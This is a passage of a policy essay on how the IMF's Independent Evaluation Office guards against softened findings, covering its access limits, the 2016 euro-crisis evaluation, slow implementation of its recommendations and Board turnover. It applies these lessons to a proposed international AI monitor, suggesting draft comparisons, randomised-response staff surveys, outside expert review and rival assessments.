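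A signed dissent keeps a warning on record when the majority rejects it. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrote a secret joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. Both were right. The public version, which the CIA released that month, mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and left out the State Department's broader dissent. Members of Congress could read the full estimate, but few did before they voted to authorise the war. A right to dissent therefore matters most when it covers the summary that people will read.

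## Independent evaluation of the monitor

Change logs and signed dissents help only if somebody later reads them and asks why a warning disappeared. The Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) does this work at the IMF, and its 2011 evaluation described how staff had censored themselves before the financial crisis. The IMF opened the office in 2001, after the Asian crisis had shaken confidence in the IMF's work. The office has about 15 staff and costs roughly $7 million a year, around half a per cent of the IMF's running costs.

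### How the office works

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) answers to the Executive Board, which appoints its director for a single six-year term and can extend it by a year at most. The director can't join the IMF's regular staff afterwards, and so has no reason to please management in the hope of a second term or a later staff job. But the Board can end the appointment at any time, and the *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) mentions neither grounds for dismissal nor a hearing. Governments removed José Bustani from the OPCW without a hearing.

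The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses its topics and methods and hires its staff, most of whom come from outside the IMF. The office draws up its own budget, separate from management's, for the Board to approve. IMF staff must give evaluators the documents and interviews they request, and evaluators contact staff directly without telling their managers.

The IMF's evaluators are not allowed to see legally privileged papers, personnel files or anything in management's "zone of privacy", which covers the top five officials' confidential communications with anyone outside the organisation and within and between their own offices. If a finance minister telephoned a deputy managing director to complain about a draft, the zone would cover the record of the call. Evaluators could find the sentence that changed and interview the economist who changed it, yet never learn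 who had asked for the change. The lawyers who investigated *Doing Business* traced the pressure over China's data to the offices of the World Bank's president and chief executive. Under the IMF's rule, they might have had to stop at the team that altered the figures.

IMF management and staff comment on the evaluation office's drafts, but evaluators don't have to accept the comments. Once the office's director approves a report, nobody may change it except to correct minor factual errors. Under its founding terms, the office is expected to publish reports promptly unless the Board decides otherwise in exceptional circumstances. Evaluators also need a government's consent to reveal what it told the IMF in confidence.

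### From a recommendation to a change

When the office makes recommendations, the managing director sends the Board a written response to each one. Directors who don't comment on a recommendation count as supporting her view of it. Suppose she opposes a recommendation, nine of the 25 directors speak for it, four speak against it and 12 are silent. If each director counts equally, the recommendation loses by 16 to 9, although most of those who spoke supported it. A director who doesn't want to offend a large shareholder can help defeat the recommendation by staying silent.

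Collyns and Loungani report in *Independent Evaluation at the IMF* that the IMF's Board has endorsed almost all of the evaluators' recommendations at least in part. But it endorses only the general recommendation, not the specific suggestions that come with it. Management then has six months to write a plan, and the IMF's internal auditors report on progress. The Board considered one of these progress reports, the *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), in November 2025.

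Collyns, who used to run the IMF's evaluation office, and Loungani, a colleague there, estimate that the IMF has carried out more than two-thirds of the actions it planned in response to evaluations completed since 2011. They call their book "akin to a self-evaluation", so their figures may be generous. Progress was slowest on personnel matters, on actions that required deep institutional change, and on actions meant to produce results rather than documents. Since 2018 management has tried to make its plans specific and measurable. The plans now consist largely of products such as guidance notes, which are easier to mark as complete than changes in habits.

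This pattern harms candor because the career incentives that kept economists quiet before 2008 are a personnel matter. An IMF department can issue a new guidance note within a year, but staff will believe dissent is safe only after they see several dissenters promoted.

The Board also changes too quickly to hold management to its promises. Collyns and Kim found in *How Independent Evaluation Strengthens IMF Governance* that the median Executive Director had served for less than two years, and that the committee overseeing the office had five chairs between 2017 and 2022. An evaluation takes 23 months on average, so a typical director who helps discuss the choice of topic may have left before the report arrives. John McIntire, a blogger who criticises the IMF, alleges in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (2026), without giving examples, that Board members angle for undemanding jobs in the IMF's management.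 The office's own director is barred from such jobs, and a monitor could remove the suspicion by applying the same bar to its board.

### Evenhandedness since 2014

In 2016, two years after the office's review of recurring issues, the IMF adopted a complaints procedure for governments that think their reviews were unfair. A government can raise the matter with staff and, if that fails, ask for a formal assessment, which the IMF does itself.

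Governments have rarely used the IMF's complaint procedure, but that doesn't mean there are few problems. The procedure suits a government that thinks staff were too harsh on it, while a government has little reason to complain about a report that was too kind to it. A smaller member that thought staff had gone easy on the United States would need to show that the two countries' circumstances were alike, and to accuse the IMF's largest shareholder of receiving favours. An AI monitor should therefore accept complaints of leniency from any member, researcher or company, and send them to someone outside the secretariat.

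In 2017 staff gave the Board a status report on the recurring issues, and a year later the evaluators reviewed governance again. They found progress, including more votes for emerging economies. But the Board still reached its consensus "in the shadow of voting power", as Collyns and Kim put it, so proposals from management and staff were likely to be closer to the interests of the largest shareholders.

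In December 2025 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) published *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), which found that the IMF's advice to surplus and deficit countries was uneven. The IEO timed the evaluation to feed into the IMF's 2026 review of its surveillance, according to *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaigning group. The Project says the evaluation confirmed many findings of groups like itself. Evaluators have a better chance of influencing a scheduled decision if they publish shortly before it rather than whenever they finish.

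The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes that the 2026 review followed criticism from the United States. In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had urged the IMF to tell hard truths to all its members and complained, with China in mind, that it was playing down global imbalances. His concern about China's surplus was reasonable. But when the largest shareholder asks for more candor, it usually wants candor about other countries, and staff who comply may be yielding to pressure just as they would by softening a report.

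One of the review's three stated aims was "traction", meaning influence on what governments do. Before the review ended, the former IMF official Martin Mühleisen asked for a commitment to include a section in the report on each large economy about the harm its policies do to others, with numbers where possible. He also asked for a standing requirement to cite those findings in the IMF's global publications, and for protection against dilution during clearance. He wanted management to name countries more often in its speeches. He thought none of this needed new legal powers.

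The Executive Board concluded the review on 17 September 2026, according to McIntire. Outsiders can judge its effect on candor by whether the *World Economic Outlook* names the countries whose policies endanger others or calls them "some large economies", and by whether the IMF publishes evidence on how clearance changes drafts. They can also check whether the next American review is on time, since the last one was delayed by eight months.

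It is hard to credit the office with the blunter reports on China and the United States in 2026. Its 2011 evaluation gave critics inside the IMF a document to cite and made self-censorship an acceptable subject there, which probably helped. But American tariffs and deficits were also unusually easy for economists to criticise. Evaluators described similar problems in 2011, 2014 and 2018, which suggests that they have been better at identifying problems than at getting them fixed.

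### The euro-crisis evaluation

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office faced its most difficult test in July 2016, when it published its evaluation of the IMF's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. Senior officials had intervened before the report came out. The evaluators wrote that staff had prepared many documents outside the regular channels, and that they could not find written records on some sensitive matters. In some cases they could not establish who had made a decision or what information that person had. They concluded that the IMF's handling of the crisis had contributed to the impression that it treated Europe differently.

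The evaluators recommended procedures to limit political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. Christine Lagarde, then managing director, agreed that the analysis should be independent, but replied that the evaluators had not shown that it wasn't, and that she saw no need for new procedures. She was right that they lacked proof, but this was partly because the records were missing. Political intervention is harder to prove in an organisation that keeps fewer records.

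The episode shows that the office could publish a damaging report over the objections of powerful people. It also shows why an evaluator's right to see documents is of little use unless staff have a duty to create them. An AI monitor's log of changes should therefore include any conversation, even with the monitor's head, in which a government or developer asks for a change to a finding. Evaluators should be able to read those records, even if the public can't.

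### Whether late evaluation can improve a warning

The 2011 evaluation appeared more than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It could improve the historical record, but it came too late to improve the warning that governments needed in 2006. Some delay is unavoidable because evaluators cannot check a forecast until the events have happened, but much of the delay comes from how the office is designed.

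The office's evaluations have averaged nine background papers and an overview of about 28,000 words. Its terms also forbid it to interfere with current operations, including loans under negotiation, so it normally sets a cut-off date near the start of an evaluation and examines only internal material from before then. It may still use later public information. The newest internal evidence can therefore be more than a year old when readers see it. Management's plan can take another six months, so the remedy may begin nearly two and a half years after the evaluators started work. By then, a frontier developer that releases a model every three months would have released nine more.

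Late evaluation could still improve future warnings, because an economist who knows that somebody will read her first draft in five years has a little more reason to write it honestly. The effect is weak if the evaluators never identify who was right. Several speakers at a conference on the second decade of the IMF's evaluation office wanted it to keep favouring learning over accountability. IMF staff had slowly come to accept the office because it seemed to help them learn instead of punishing failure. This approach helps evaluators get frank interviews, but it leaves staff with almost as much incentive to stay silent as before. Evaluators could praise the people who gave early warnings, by name and with their consent, without naming those who were wrong.

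Pablo García-Silva, Daouda Sembene and Zhongxia Jin, who reviewed the office for the Board in 2024, warned against its work becoming routine. On their recommendation, the office now also evaluates policies while they are still under way. It aims to finish most work in about 18 months and some narrower studies in 12. The IEO's *2025 Annual Report* describes its study of the IMF's climate work as one of these early evaluations. This is an improvement, but a 12-month study would still come too late to correct a softened finding about an AI model.

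### Faster checks for an AI monitor

The IMF's evaluators look at policies and themes and don't routinely review individual country reports, which makes sense for an organisation with 191 members. An AI monitor might issue only a dozen major reports a year, few enough for evaluators to check every one.

| Check | How often | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the first complete draft with the published text | Within a month of each report | Softening by managers, lawyers and the board | Softening before the first draft |
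| Anonymous staff survey | Once or twice a year | Pressure and self-censorship that staff recognise | Mistakes that everyone shares |
| Outside experts on drafts | Each major report | Weak reasoning and some shared mistakes | Biases that the experts also hold |
| Rival assessment | Whenever a rival has the evidence | A finding milder than the evidence supports | Anything the rival can't see |
| Full evaluation | Every two or three years | Causes that run through many reports | The chance to correct those reports in time |

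Comparing drafts is the cheapest of these checks. In the invented AI case, an evaluator would see that the legal office changed "appears to have exceeded" to "may have exceeded" and could ask what new evidence justified the change, but would not see that the team leader had first thought of writing "exceeded". Language models could flag such changes in minutes. The IMF's evaluators already use them to classify information from staff reports, and Amgalan and colleagues used them on thousands of reports. But the best models come from the companies that an AI monitor would be judging, so people should compare the drafts of important findings themselves.

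Surveys can reveal what a team leader chose not to write if they include a question about it. Mühleisen's version covers whether messages get through clearance intact. A second question should cover whether the respondent left out or softened a finding because she expected somebody to object. Many people would hesitate to answer yes, especially in a team of five that covers one developer.

Evaluators can estimate the share of staff who have softened a finding by using randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes therefore does not show that the person softened a finding. If a share π of the staff did so, the expected share of yes answers, y, is ½ + π/2, so the evaluator can estimate π as 2y − 1. If 60 of 100 analysts answer yes, the estimate is 20%.

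This privacy reduces precision. With 100 answers, an estimate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be almost anywhere from 1% to 39%. If a direct question produced the same 20%, the margin would be about 8 points, provided that people answered honestly. A small monitor would learn more from direct questions if its staff trusted whoever ran the survey. Mühleisen suggests the IMF's Risk Office for this role, but staff may speak more freely to evaluators who don't work for management. The monitor should also commit in advance to publishing the results, because managers are most likely to withhold bad ones.

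Outside experts can catch errors that staff surveys miss, because staff who sincerely share a mistake will report no pressure. The IMF's evaluators send their own work to external reviewers. The IPCC invites comments from hundreds of experts and later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can see which objections the authors dismissed. For an AI monitor, three or four experts with access to the evidence could comment within two weeks. The evaluator should choose them, since managers might pick sympathetic ones. They should read the first complete draft, because in the years before 2008 the IMF's internal reviewers came in too late to change much. Outside experts can't catch a mistake that their whole profession shares, and experts on frontier AI are fewer than economists and have closer ties to the companies.

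A rival assessment doesn't depend on the monitor's cooperation. From 2003 William White, then economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks, warned that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of credit. His employer depended on the same rich countries as the IMF, so dependence alone can't explain the IMF's silence. His warnings hardly changed what the IMF wrote, though. A rival assessment reveals the monitor's softness only to readers who compare the two, and it works better if the monitor has to explain any disagreement in writing.

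Rival evaluators can also work quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about three months later, and could question the company's wording because it had read the private version. An outside institute that hadn't seen the private evidence could say only that a monitor's finding sounded mild. The monitor could solve this by giving the same logs to a second team, perhaps from a national AI institute in a third country, and publishing both estimates. In the invented case, a second estimate near 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations would make "may have exceeded" very hard to defend.

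An AI monitor has less reason than the IMF to keep evaluators away from current work, because it would have no loan negotiations to upset. Its evaluators could start as soon as it issues a finding, though inspectors would still need protection from constant second-guessing during a visit. The evaluator should report to all members and the public at the same time. If it reported only to a board run by the US and China, it would be asking those governments to act on complaints that the monitor had been lenient towards them. The evaluator could then publish the inspectors' original wording, and say who changed it, while the inspected model is still in use.
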